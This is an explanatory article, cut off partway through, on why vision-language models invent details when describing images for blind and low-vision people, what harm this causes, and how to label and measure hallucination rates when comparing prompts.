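# Hallucination in AI image descriptions for blind people, and how prompts raise or lower it

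## How AI describes images for blind people, and why it invents details

Blind and low-vision people use AI to get descriptions of photographs, screens, printed pages and their surroundings. They might point a phone at a shelf or select a picture on a web page, and a few seconds later a synthetic voice or braille display delivers a description. The description comes from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers call it hallucination when a model's description includes something without visual evidence for it in the image. Each such claim is an invented detail, whether it concerns an object, an attribute, a number, a relation between two things or a piece of text. Omissions are a separate fault, so a description of a kitchen that leaves out the chairs is incomplete but contains no invented detail.

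### The tools in use

Be My AI is one of the best-known phone apps for describing images. It is part of Be My Eyes, which also connects blind callers with sighted volunteers. The user takes a picture, hears a description, and can then tap "Ask more" to ask further questions or add photos from other angles. According to Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, the feature runs on OpenAI's GPT model, and users can always call a volunteer instead. The company reports over 750,000 users in *The app that describes the world for you*, and the app's Windows and macOS versions describe the computer's screen and documents. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that reads text, describes photos and identifies products. On October 1, 2026, Google added Guided Vision to its Gemini Live assistant. It describes what the phone's camera is pointing at in real time and can tell the user to pan right,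 tilt down or step back when the view is poor, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*.

Screen readers, the programs that speak or braille whatever is on a display, now also describe images. JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, has separate commands to describe the current picture, the current window and the whole screen. According to *Picture Smart AI*, a guide to the feature from JAWS's maker, Freedom Scientific, users first get a short description and can then request longer ones from ChatGPT and Claude. In May, Apple (2026) announced an Image Explorer for VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, that gives detailed descriptions of photographs, scanned bills and personal records. Ozer (2026), in *What's new with voiceover on iOS 27*, tried a test version in June and found that it also gives a short description of every image and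 a detailed one on request.

NV Access left AI image descriptions out of version 2026.1 of NVDA, another screen reader for Windows, because they were too unreliable. It had tested a model small enough to run on the user's own computer, which tended to hallucinate, especially on material other than photographs. *Add warnings to AI image descriptions* records that the developers responded by putting "Could be" in front of each description, but testers called the descriptions very poor and inaccurate, according to Christensen (2026) in *In-Process is out*. For now, he points users to add-ons, which he considers quite accurate and which generally send the picture to a model running elsewhere. NV Access' *NVDA Roadmap* lists on-device description as a long-term priority.

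### Descriptions on request, and alt text

The same kind of model can write alt text, the short text attached to an image on a page that a screen reader speaks in place of the image. Publishing software can draft alt text from the picture for the author to accept, edit or delete. On the Be My Eyes website, for example, the alt text for a photo of a man in a blue jacket with a white cane ends with the note "Generated with Be My AI".

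The two uses differ in whether a sighted person can check the description before the blind person receives it. A sighted author who gets a draft that mentions an object not in the picture can see the mistake and delete it. The author also knows why the picture is on the page, which is information the model may lack. When a blind person requests a description, the model's text goes directly to them, and they cannot compare it with the image.

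This protection depends on the author reading the draft. If a publisher generates ten thousand alt texts and nobody checks them, the invented details get published. The listener is then worse off than with a requested description, because a screen reader speaks machine-written alt text exactly as it speaks human-written text, whereas someone who asks Be My AI about a photo at least knows that an AI is answering. NV Access has kept AI descriptions separate from the page's own text for a related reason. When James (2025) called for accuracy in the discussion *NVDA and accuracy on the web*, an NV Access staff member replied that many users value having NVDA repeat exactly what is on a page, without guesses that may be wrong.

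### From pixels to sentences

A vision-language model handles only numbers, so the picture must first be converted into them. In the common design, software scales the image and cuts it into small squares. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 squares. The model's vision encoder then converts each square into a long list of numbers, called a token, that summarises what the square shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture. Fine print can be lost at this stage. If a line of text on a medicine tube is three pixels high after scaling, the tokens hold little information about which letters it contained.

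Text goes through a similar conversion. The software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of numbers. The image and text tokens then enter the language part of the model as one sequence.

The model now writes. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a probability that this token comes next, given everything in the sequence so far. The software picks one, usually among the likeliest, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on stand for the successive words, the probability of a whole description is

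P(w₁ | image, prompt) × P(w₂ | image, prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | image, prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

where the bar means "given". Each word depends on three things: the image, the prompt, and the words already written. Only the first of these is evidence about what is in front of the camera. The influence of the other two comes from training, in which the model learned from enormous amounts of text and captioned pictures which words tend to accompany which.

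Suppose a photo shows a kitchen counter with a mug and a box of tea bags, and behind it a stove in shadow with nothing on it. The model correctly writes "A kitchen counter with a mug and a box of tea bags." It then writes "On the stove is a", which has to be followed by a noun. The squares that cover the stove are dark and give little evidence of what is there, but the words "mug", "tea bags" and "stove" make "kettle" likely, because kettles very often appear near them in the captions and stories in the training data. The model might give "kettle" a probability of 45%, "pan" 25% and "pot" 15% (the figures are only for illustration). The software picks "kettle", so the description includes a kettle that is not in the photo.

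The error began a few words before "kettle". After "On the stove is a", the sentence has to name an object, so hardly any continuation is true. "The stove is empty" would have been true, but it was improbable from the start because captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. The model then computes its next words from a sequence that includes the kettle, and may add that it is steel, with its spout to the left. If the user asks "Is it steaming?", the answer also builds on a conversation in which the kettle exists. Longer descriptions give this more chances to happen, which is one reason the amount of detail requested matters.

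Details invented this way are plausible because of how the model generates them. It adds a kettle to a kitchen, not a bicycle, so common sense won't help the listener spot the error. The system also doesn't check the finished sentence against the picture unless the developer adds a step for that. And because the listener doesn't hear the model's probabilities, "kettle" at 45% sounds as certain as "mug" at 99%.

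Older software was cruder but gave some indication of how certain its descriptions were. In an example from Freedom Scientific, the previous version of its JAWS feature listed tags for a photo of people on a beach, separating those that "describe the photo" from those that "probably" do and one that "possibly" does. The AI version writes flowing sentences without these grades. Its short description has six friends, some of them singing and one playing the guitar. Its long description goes through the people one by one, with their clothes and gestures, but mentions neither a guitar nor any singing. Somebody who can see the photo can quickly check which is right. A blind person who reads both descriptions can tell that they do not fit together well, which is useful and is the reason Freedom Scientific's users gave for wanting two services, but cannot tell from this which one to believe.

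### Where prompts act

The model receives two pieces of text along with the image. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before any user message. The user prompt is the request sent with a particular image. Either the user writes it ("What is the expiry date?") or the app sends a fixed request when the user only takes a picture. Blind users rarely see the system prompt, and in many apps they do not see the first user prompt either.

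StreetReaderAI is a research system that describes Google Street View for blind people. A diagram in *StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, 2025) shows that the model receives the developer's fixed prompt together with an optional user profile (one example mentions a cane and a service dog), information about the location and the user's current view. Google Research describes two versions of the developer's prompt. The default emphasises navigation and safety for blind pedestrians, and a "tour guide" version also asks for history and architecture. The same model can therefore give two quite different descriptions of the same street corner, depending on which version it receives.

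Both prompts affect the second stage, the writing. They come before the description in the sequence, so they shift the probability of every word in it. An instruction to report only what is visible may make "The stove is empty" more likely and "On the stove is a" less likely. An instruction to paint a vivid picture may do the opposite. In the common design, the vision encoder does not receive the prompt, so it processes the image the same way every time. A prompt can therefore change how the model interprets weak evidence, and whether it states in the description that the evidence is weak, but it cannot restore letters that were lost in scaling. A prompt also does not retrain the model, so the association between tea bags and kettles remains and competes with the instruction each time.

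### Why the error matters more to a blind listener

A sighted person who reads about a kettle that is not there can glance at the photo and move on, but the consequences can be larger for blind users. A 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit, gives an idea of how often blind users notice these consequences. AFB's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) is based on the survey and covers 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), an AFB report published in August 2026, looks more closely at the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, of whom 290 were blind or had low vision.

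In that group, 51% used AI descriptions at least once a day, and 61 people (21%) said that the AI had made a mistake that hurt them. Among the 332 sighted users, with and without other disabilities, 29 (9%) said the same. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the rate is higher for blind users because they cannot check a description by eye, and because some rely on it for financial or medical information, where mistakes do more harm. More frequent use probably also contributes, since the report gives daily use among sighted people as 9%. Its frequency figures for sighted people add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong, but the gap in daily use is too wide for a correction to close.

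People often use these tools for tasks in which a single wrong word matters. Among blind and low-vision respondents, 93% used AI to read text, the most common use, and 76% used it to find out details of objects, such as what is in a can. One respondent used an AI tool to help with tax forms that a screen reader could not handle, and a human check then found errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent said the error was luckily an obvious one, and now confirms such things with a human. If the tool had said "apply twice a day" when the label said once, the respondent would have had no reason to doubt it.

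These are self-reports, and people can report only the errors they discovered, so the 21% probably understates how many users an error has ever hurt. The undercount is likely larger for blind respondents than for sighted ones, who find mistakes more easily. The 21% is also a share of users, not descriptions. Someone who met one harmful mistake in a year of daily use counts the same as someone who met twenty, so developers can't compare the figure with an error rate from a test. Disabled users in the survey, including blind users, rated the descriptions as somewhat more accurate than nondisabled users did, with 59% choosing "mostly accurate" compared with 52%. They may have gotten better results on the tasks they bring to the tool, or mistakes may have gone unnoticed, and the survey data can't show which explanation is right.

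Blind users can catch invented details when they have something to check the description against. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI in its early period, when it ran on GPT-4. Four had encountered made-up details in descriptions of their surroundings. One woman was told that there was an object behind her. She investigated, found nothing, and then asked a sighted person, who confirmed that nothing was there. Another was told of objects next to her dogs and knew the description was wrong because she knew her own home. A third participant praised the app for telling him about things "that I didn't even know were there", but users have nothing to check such descriptions against. Sometimes users discover an error too late. Sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* describes a woman who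 picks the box the AI has pointed out and finds only afterwards that the answer was wrong.

The manufacturers acknowledge the risk in general terms. Apple warns in a footnote to its announcement that people should not rely on VoiceOver where they could come to harm, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition. Google likewise warns against using Guided Vision to get around safely or detect obstacles, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026). But a general warning does not help a user judge a particular description. Major commercial tools do not indicate how reliable each output is, according to a review in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters* covered in Bioengineer.org's *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026).

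## Choosing test images and deciding what counts as an invented detail

To measure how often a tool invents details, a developer has to run it on a set of images and compare each description with its picture. The result depends on which images the developer chooses and which statements count as invented. With the same model and prompt, a developer who uses sharp holiday photos and excuses every guess will get a much lower rate than one who uses blurred photos of tins and counts guesses as inventions.

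### Images like the ones users take

Researchers usually test vision-language models on pictures that sighted people took and shared online. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, told Sciencenews.dk that the subject in these pictures is clear and the answers are obvious. In a blind person's photo, a product may be out of focus, half outside the frame or upside down, and the photographer may not know it.

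For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to describe images. About two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of identifying a product. More than 45% relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to read medication labels, and more than half checked product descriptions with a sighted person rarely or less often.

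The researchers then took photos from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures by blind people. Five crowd workers had already marked each photo for problems such as blur, bad framing, rotation and poor lighting. The researchers kept only photos that at least three of the five could describe. A photo went into the good group if four or five workers saw no problem, and into the poor group if four or five agreed on a particular problem. For rotation, two researchers checked the photos again and counted products as rotated only if they were turned more than 45 degrees. One researcher recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo, and a second confirmed them. They dropped photos if they could not identify the product.

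Four models described the remaining 1,859 photos using the same prompt. Four researchers marked the 7,436 descriptions right or wrong without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement on a trial batch was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows the share of products each model identified correctly.

| Problem with the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
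|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.5% | 67.4% | 35.5% | 35.1% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 26.5% | 16.7% |

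GPT-4.1 failed on fewer than 2 in 100 good photos but on 1 in 4 poor ones. Someone who tested only on good photos would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Newer models may handle blur better, but developers can only find out by testing them on blurred photos.

The prompt may have made some of these errors more likely. It asked for the brand and variety, and it told the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. A model that could read only half a label was therefore asked to name the product without being asked to say that the other half was missing. The researchers did not try a second prompt, so it is unclear how many errors this one caused. People could recognise every product in the set, but a developer's own set should also include some photos that nobody can make out, because the tool will receive such photos and a correct description of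 them contains very little detail.

The mix of subjects should also resemble what users photograph. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, logged two weeks of photos by 20 blind and low-vision people. After adjusting for heavy users, they found that 21% of uses were to identify something, 14% to read text, numbers or graphics, and 9% to learn about a feature such as colour. The goal was unknown in 22%. About two-thirds of uses were in homes. Sensitive material such as medical details, financial papers or faces appeared in 16.5% of entries, so anyone who collects real photos needs the users' consent. Leaving out all such photos would remove many of the labels and letters where a mistake does the most harm.

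Some objects that are common in blind people's homes are rare in training data. For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) asked 106 people with visual impairments what they used AI for and where it failed. They used the answers to build five tests: describing photos, answering questions in 35 languages, reading braille, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos. They ran the tests on twelve small open models, though not every model was given every test. In videos recorded by blind and low-vision people, the models scored 52% to 70% on everyday objects but only 21% to 44% on assistive items such as canes, braille displays and liquid level indicators. Only one of the eight models tested on transcribing braille could read it.

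### Splitting a description into claims

A sentence like "Two blue mugs stand on a wooden table" can be right about the table and wrong about the mugs, so the tester breaks each description into separate claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) has a model do this using rules a person could also follow. Each claim must state one fact, name its subject instead of saying "it", and add nothing to the original. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) also forbids overlap, so "a dog is running" should not produce a second claim that a dog is moving. But it uses larger claims, keeping the subject, verb and place together if they form one event, and as few of them as possible.

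Either claim size works if the tester uses it consistently. The per-claim rate is the number of invented claims divided by the total number of claims, so splitting the true parts of a description into more claims lowers the rate even if the description stays the same.

Splitting the text before looking at the picture is also safer, because a person who already knows the mugs are wrong might split that part of the sentence differently from the rest. In *VisExMEM* (2026), the model that splits captions receives only the text.

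### Labelling each claim

The labeller then opens the image at full size and marks each claim "supported" if the image shows it, "contradicted" if the image shows something else, or "impossible to tell" if the image does not settle the matter. *Atomic Visual Entailment* uses the equivalent labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

Contradicted claims count as invented details, and so do impossible-to-tell claims that the model states as fact, because the image supports neither. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which sets out a labelling scheme for human annotators, also counts factual claims that the image cannot verify as hallucinations. Recording the two labels separately is still useful, because a new prompt may affect one more than the other. A contradicted claim often means that the model misread something in view, while an impossible-to-tell claim means that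 it added something.

Each kind of claim needs a rule that the labellers agree on in advance. *ZINA* (2025) sorts errors into types that include objects, attributes, relations and text, and *HalluScope* (2026) separates wrong counts from wrong positions. For descriptions written for blind people, the rules might be:

- For objects, ask whether the thing is there at all. If a description invents a kettle and then calls it steel, both claims are wrong, but the labeller should note that the second depends on the first.
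- For attributes such as colour, material and condition, accept any word that a reasonable person might use. Navy and black can look the same in poor light.
- For counts, require the exact number for small groups, and decide beforehand how far off "about twenty" can be.
- For positions, take left and right from the point of view of the person holding the camera, unless the description says otherwise.
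- For text that the model reads out, compare it character by character. One wrong digit makes the claim false.

Labellers should check claims against the image rather than someone else's description of it, although this is slower. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports a recheck by two volunteers of 150 sentences that had been labelled contradicted with the help of written reference descriptions. Of these, 139 (92.7%) did conflict with the image, three were true and only disagreed with the reference, and eight were ambiguous or concerned something partly hidden. An error this small hardly matters for a rough estimate, but it could matter more with blind people's photos, because Garg and colleagues found that the crowd workers' captions in VizWiz varied in whether they identified the product correctly.

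At least two people should label part of the set independently. The tester should then look at where they disagree, especially over "impossible to tell", because disagreements over that label often reveal a missing rule. *VisExMEM* leaves out "cannot judge" answers when it calculates agreement on single claims, so its agreement score would not reflect these disagreements.

### One description, claim by claim

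Suppose a photo shows a white plastic bottle standing to the right of one blue mug on a wooden table. The label shows "ibuprofen", "200 mg" and an expiry date, but the brand name is on the side facing away from the camera. Nothing else in the room is visible. The tool generates this description: "A white bottle of Advil ibuprofen 400 mg stands to the left of two blue mugs on a wooden kitchen table. The scene has a calm morning feel."

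| Claim | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bottle | Object | Supported |
| The bottle is white | Attribute | Supported |
| The brand is Advil | Attribute | Impossible to tell |
| The label says ibuprofen | Text | Supported |
| The label says 400 mg | Text | Contradicted |
| There is at least one mug | Object | Supported |
| There are two mugs | Count | Contradicted |
| The visible mug is blue | Attribute | Supported |
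| The bottle is to the left of the mug | Position | Contradicted |
| There is a table | Object | Supported |
| The table is wooden | Attribute | Supported |
| The table is in a kitchen | Setting | Impossible to tell |
| It is morning | Setting | Impossible to tell |

Six of the thirteen claims are invented, so the per-claim rate for this description is 46%. In the per-description rate, it counts once because it has at least one invented detail. A tester who prefers larger pieces might treat "a white bottle", "two blue mugs" and "a wooden kitchen table" as one claim each. That would leave eight claims, six of them still wrong, for a rate of 75%. A developer comparing two prompts therefore has to split both sets of descriptions the same way.

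### Moods, brands and what lies outside the frame

The table omits the word "calm" because no picture can prove it true or false. *IntroConformal* leaves out such phrases, including "a serene backdrop", before it checks anything. They are still worth counting separately because some users object to them. One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues called it "manipulative" when the AI described a "warm setting", and said that an app should not tell her how to feel. A mood phrase can also contain a factual claim, such as "morning" here, which needs a label.

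Feelings that the model attributes to people or animals need more care. In their example of a cat photo, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues classed what the cat is feeling as unanswerable, although the photo can show whether it is awake. By the same reasoning, a photo can support "the woman is smiling", but "the woman is happy about the gift" is impossible to tell.

Brand names are difficult because a guess from partial evidence is sometimes justified. In the product-photo study, one picture showed part of a bag of Tide Pods detergent with some of the letters cut off. GPT-4.1 and Gemini completed the name correctly, and the visible letters and colours were good evidence for it. Another picture showed a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with "Zero" in view and "Sprite" out of the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models said Pepsi. A workable rule is to accept a brand name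 only if the labeller can point to something in the image that distinguishes that brand from its competitors. A lucky guess is then labelled "impossible to tell", even if the tester knows it is right.

The same rule applies to settings. A visible sink and stove support "kitchen", but a tabletop alone does not, even if the room is probably a kitchen. Labellers tend to accept unsupported settings because they sound reasonable, which is also why the model produces them.

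Existing schemes treat hedged claims, such as "this appears to be Advil", differently. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* does not mark expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, on the grounds that they are desirable. *IntroConformal* removes the hedge and checks the bare claim. This choice can change which prompt looks better. If a new prompt makes the model add "appears to" to every guess, the hallucination rate falls under the first scheme but stays the same under the second. A hedged false claim may still mislead a listener who cannot see the image, so the best solution is to label the claim as if it had no hedge, note that it had one, and report the rate under both schemes.

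### Omissions and consequences

The description of the ibuprofen bottle also left out the expiry date, which is an omission and should be counted separately from invented details. If both kinds of error share one score, a developer cannot tell whether a new prompt reduced invention or just made the descriptions include more. Omissions still need to be counted, because a tool that described every photo as "an object" would invent almost nothing but be useless.

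*PoSh* (2025), which evaluates detailed descriptions with accessibility as one of its intended uses, treats mistakes and omissions separately. Its annotators first mark the mistakes in the generated description, then go through a correct description of the same image and mark whatever the generated one lacks. A developer can check for omissions using a short list of what matters in each photo, such as the product, brand, variety and any warning. The description's coverage is the share of listed items it mentions.

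Users notice omissions more often than inventions. In a survey by Garg and colleagues, respondents rated how often they met various errors from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very frequently"). Accurate descriptions that lacked critical information averaged 3.82, compared with 3.01 for extra incorrect details and 2.66 for completely made-up descriptions. But a convincing invention can be harder to notice than a missing detail, such as a flavour, so the true gap may be smaller.

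The accuracy figures from the product photos count both omitted and invented details as errors. The researchers marked Llama wrong when it recognised a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets as "Lemon Head" candy but left out "chewy" and "& Friends". They also marked Gemini wrong when it described a blurred tin of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. The study aimed to measure whether people got the details they needed, and both failures matter to someone choosing food. GPT-4.1's 25% failure rate on poor photos is therefore not a hallucination rate.

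Invented details also differ in how much harm they can cause, but a per-claim rate counts a harmful one the same as a wrong colour. One survey respondent said an AI tool identified tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Another had used the wrong variety of a lotion and learned that it had left a white cast on her skin only when someone told her.

*VIABLE* (2026), a test of judge models on answers to blind users' questions, has the judge rank failures by severity. The failure types include wrong objects or attributes, wrong positions, misread text, omissions, conclusions beyond the evidence, and advice that creates a physical risk. The judge names at most two failures per answer, so the method identifies the worst mistakes but cannot count them all. A developer needs both a full count and a grade for each error. Three grades are probably enough: no practical effect,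 wasted time or embarrassment, and possible harm to health, safety or money. In the ibuprofen example, the false 400 mg belongs in the most serious grade, the wrong position in the middle one, and the mention of morning in the least serious.

The grade should reflect what a user might reasonably do with the information, since the tester rarely knows who will use the description. For most people, getting pears instead of peaches is a small disappointment. Reporting the number of errors in each grade is also better than combining them into a weighted score, because nobody can say how many wrong colours are as serious as one wrong dose.

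### What labelling found in everyday use

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used a simpler version of this procedure in a study of real use. They built VisionPal, an app modelled on Seeing AI, and gave it to 20 people, 13 blind and 7 with low vision. Each person used it for two weeks between October and December 2024. Participants took photos, received descriptions, could ask follow-up questions, and rated the result. They produced 551 diary entries.

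The app used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and its only instructions were a three-sentence prompt. The first sentence was "Can you describe what is in this image?" The second asked for a one-sentence answer and told the model to leave out anything a blind person would probably know already. The third was a request for details "very likely useful to a blind or low vision person". The researchers kept the descriptions short so that participants would ask questions.

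The researchers gave each first description 3 points if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. Of the 550 descriptions with a score, 505 (91.8%) got 3 points, 41 got 2 and 4 got 1, so about 8% had at least one hallucination. One of the worst descriptions presented a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

Follow-up questions went less well. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photo. They sorted the responses to those 549 into seven categories.

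| Category | What the response did | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answered fully, without errors | 311 |
| Partially correct | Left something out but stated nothing false | 35 |
| Partially incorrect | Mixed true and false information | 43 |
| Incorrect | Gave only false information | 79 |
| Abstained | Stated that it could not provide the information | 59 |
| No response | Failed or timed out | 18 |
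| Ignored | Gave only unrelated information | 4 |

VisionPal gave partly or wholly false answers to 122 of the 549 questions, or 22.2%. But it left 81 questions unanswered, and those 122 false answers make up 26% of the 468 it did give. The 26% figure is the better guide to how far a user can trust an answer.

Reading text was the most common request and had the highest error rate. Of 156 such questions, the model gave answers with false content to 54 (34.6%), gave correct or partially correct answers to 64, and abstained on 28, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. Almost half of the answers it gave (54 of 118) contained something false. The errors included wrong cooking times, wrong addresses and a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The model did much better on questions about visual features such as colour, answering 77% correctly.

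The participants' own ratings did not reveal this. They averaged 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. Low trust ratings typically came when someone could check the answer at once. For example, one participant asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese and was told there was none, but a friend nearby could see it. User ratings therefore cannot replace labelling, although they can show which kinds of task to label first.

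The two results cannot show that short descriptions are safe and longer conversations are not, because length was only one of several things that differed between them, and it may not have differed much. The model chose what to mention in a first description and could keep to large, obvious things, whereas the user chose what to ask in a follow-up, often about small print or a detail that the first description had left out. An incomplete first description could still get full marks, but an incomplete follow-up answer could not be scored as "correct". The app also sent the whole conversation back to the model with each new question, including the original request for one sentence and any earlier mistakes. To test length, a developer would have to give the same photos to the same model under two prompts that differ only in how much they ask for.

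The participants were also experienced users of such apps, and each contributed between 5 and 62 entries. The researchers had advised them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. The exact percentages are specific to these participants and a 2024 model. The contrast between describing a scene and reading a label is more likely to carry over to other tools, because it also appears in the product photos, where the models often read a large brand name but missed the fine print.

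### Questions that the image cannot answer

These error rates exclude the 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable. Such questions are the most likely to produce invented answers, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues observed that VisionPal still gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. A test set should therefore include unanswerable questions.

Karamolegkou and colleagues took 98 videos by blind and low-vision people and wrote 294 questions about things the videos did not show. One question was about the text on a parcel, when the video showed no parcel. The seven models tested scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on these questions, compared with 56% to 78% on questions about the colour, shape or number of visible objects. Telling the models to answer "Not enough information" when necessary raised the scores, but two of them then also gave that answer to many questions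 they could have answered.

The low scores may partly come from the labelling. The guidelines for writing these questions include the pattern "Is there an X in the image?" and say the correct answer to every question is that the video does not contain enough information. A model that truthfully answers "no" could therefore lose marks. Anyone who adds unanswerable questions to a test set should accept "no" where the image shows that the thing is absent, and require the model to say it can't tell only where the thing could be out of view.

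## Measuring the rate automatically and comparing two prompts

Labelling a few hundred descriptions by hand can take days, and a developer who wants to try a dozen prompts has to repeat the work for each one. Researchers often use software instead. The oldest method still in wide use, CHAIR, compares the objects named in a caption with a list of what the image contains. Newer methods use a judge model, a second AI model instructed to find mistakes in the first one's text. Both approaches make errors, some of which can make the worse of two prompts look better.

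### How CHAIR works

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It gives two scores:

CHAIRi = absent objects named ÷ all objects named

CHAIRs = captions that name at least one absent object ÷ all captions

CHAIRi is a per-claim rate and CHAIRs a per-description rate, but both count only objects. The list of objects comes from COCO, a public collection of everyday photos for which people wrote captions and outlined objects of 80 types. The software splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 types, so "player" counts as "person". An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both, because captions leave out much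 of what a picture shows and the outlines don't cover everything people name. For instance, the outlines cover dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables.

Suppose a model writes ten captions, and the software finds these objects in them:

| Caption | Objects named | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup, spoon, bowl | none |
| 2 | person, dog, couch | none |
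| 3 | laptop, cup, keyboard, mouse | mouse |
| 4 | bottle, dining table | none |
| 5 | bus, person, traffic light | none |
| 6 | cat, bed | none |
| 7 | pizza, fork, knife, wine glass | fork, knife |
| 8 | oven, sink, refrigerator | none |
| 9 | bench, person, umbrella, handbag | none |
| 10 | apple, banana | none |

The captions mention 30 objects, and three of them are not in the images, so CHAIRi is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. Two of the ten captions mention an absent object, so CHAIRs is 20%.

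In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models on the standard set of COCO images. The models named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, which averaged about nine words. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the metric. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which the prompt is "Please help me describe the image in detail" and the model may write up to 512 tokens. Scores from that protocol are of little use for estimating how often an app that asks for one sentence will hallucinate.

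### What CHAIR misses and what it wrongly flags

The 80 types do not include kettles, so CHAIR would not count a kettle that a model invented in a description of a kitchen. It also does not check attributes, numbers, positions or text. Six of the thirteen claims in the previous section's description of the ibuprofen bottle were invented, but CHAIR would check at most the bottle, the mugs and the table. All of these are in the photo, so the description would get a perfect score.

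CHAIR also needs a list of the objects in every image. The code that Rohrbach and colleagues published relies on COCO's outlines and captions for this, so a developer who wants to use it on blind people's photos has to write the lists first. Even then, COCO's 80 object types would leave out most of what matters on a medicine label.

COCO's lists have gaps. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search 5,000 COCO images again for the same 80 types of object. The new labels cover 51,487 objects, 40% more than the original 36,781. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or in crowded scenes. The 40% figure overstates the problem for CHAIR, which only checks whether a type of object appears anywhere in the picture. An unlabelled chair doesn't affect the score if another chair in the picture is labelled.

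Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked that narrower question in *RePOPE*. Two people rechecked the labels for 500 COCO images from POPE, a test that asks models whether a given object is in a picture. Of the objects labelled present, 9.3% were absent (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, for example) and another 13.8% were debatable. CHAIR would miss such an error if a caption repeated it. Of the randomly chosen objects labelled absent, only 0.3% were visible and 1.3% were debatable. But a typical picture has about 75 types of object listed as absent, so these percentages amount to one unlisted object in every four or five pictures and one debatable object in nearly every picture. A detailed caption may well mention them.

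In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this leads to false alarms. They had LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, caption 500 random COCO images, ran CHAIR on the captions and checked the flagged cases by hand. Over 55% of the flagged hallucinations were false alarms.

Some of these false alarms came from the word matching. CHAIR counted a mention of passenger seats as a passenger, "orange juice" as an orange and "toilet bowl" as a bowl. It also flagged a car in a caption that correctly said there were no cars. In other cases an object, such as the keyboard of a laptop or a distant traffic light, was in the picture but missing from the human captions.

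The audit covers one model from 2023, and Feng and colleagues were proposing a rival metric, so the 55% may not hold elsewhere. They also checked only what CHAIR had flagged, not the inventions it had missed, so halving a CHAIR score doesn't correct it. More importantly for comparing prompts, they found that both kinds of false alarm become more common as captions get more detailed, so CHAIR will exaggerate the difference between a prompt that asks for a long description and one that asks for a short one. It may also penalise a prompt that gets the model to mention what is missing, which can be what a blind user wants to know.

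### Why coverage belongs beside every rate

The easiest way to lower a hallucination rate is to say less. If a new prompt made the model name only the most obvious object in each of the ten pictures above, both CHAIR scores could fall to zero. Suppose the pictures contain 50 listed objects in total. The model named 27 of them with the old prompt and names 10 with the new one, so coverage falls from 54% to 20%, but someone who saw only the CHAIR scores would still choose the new prompt.

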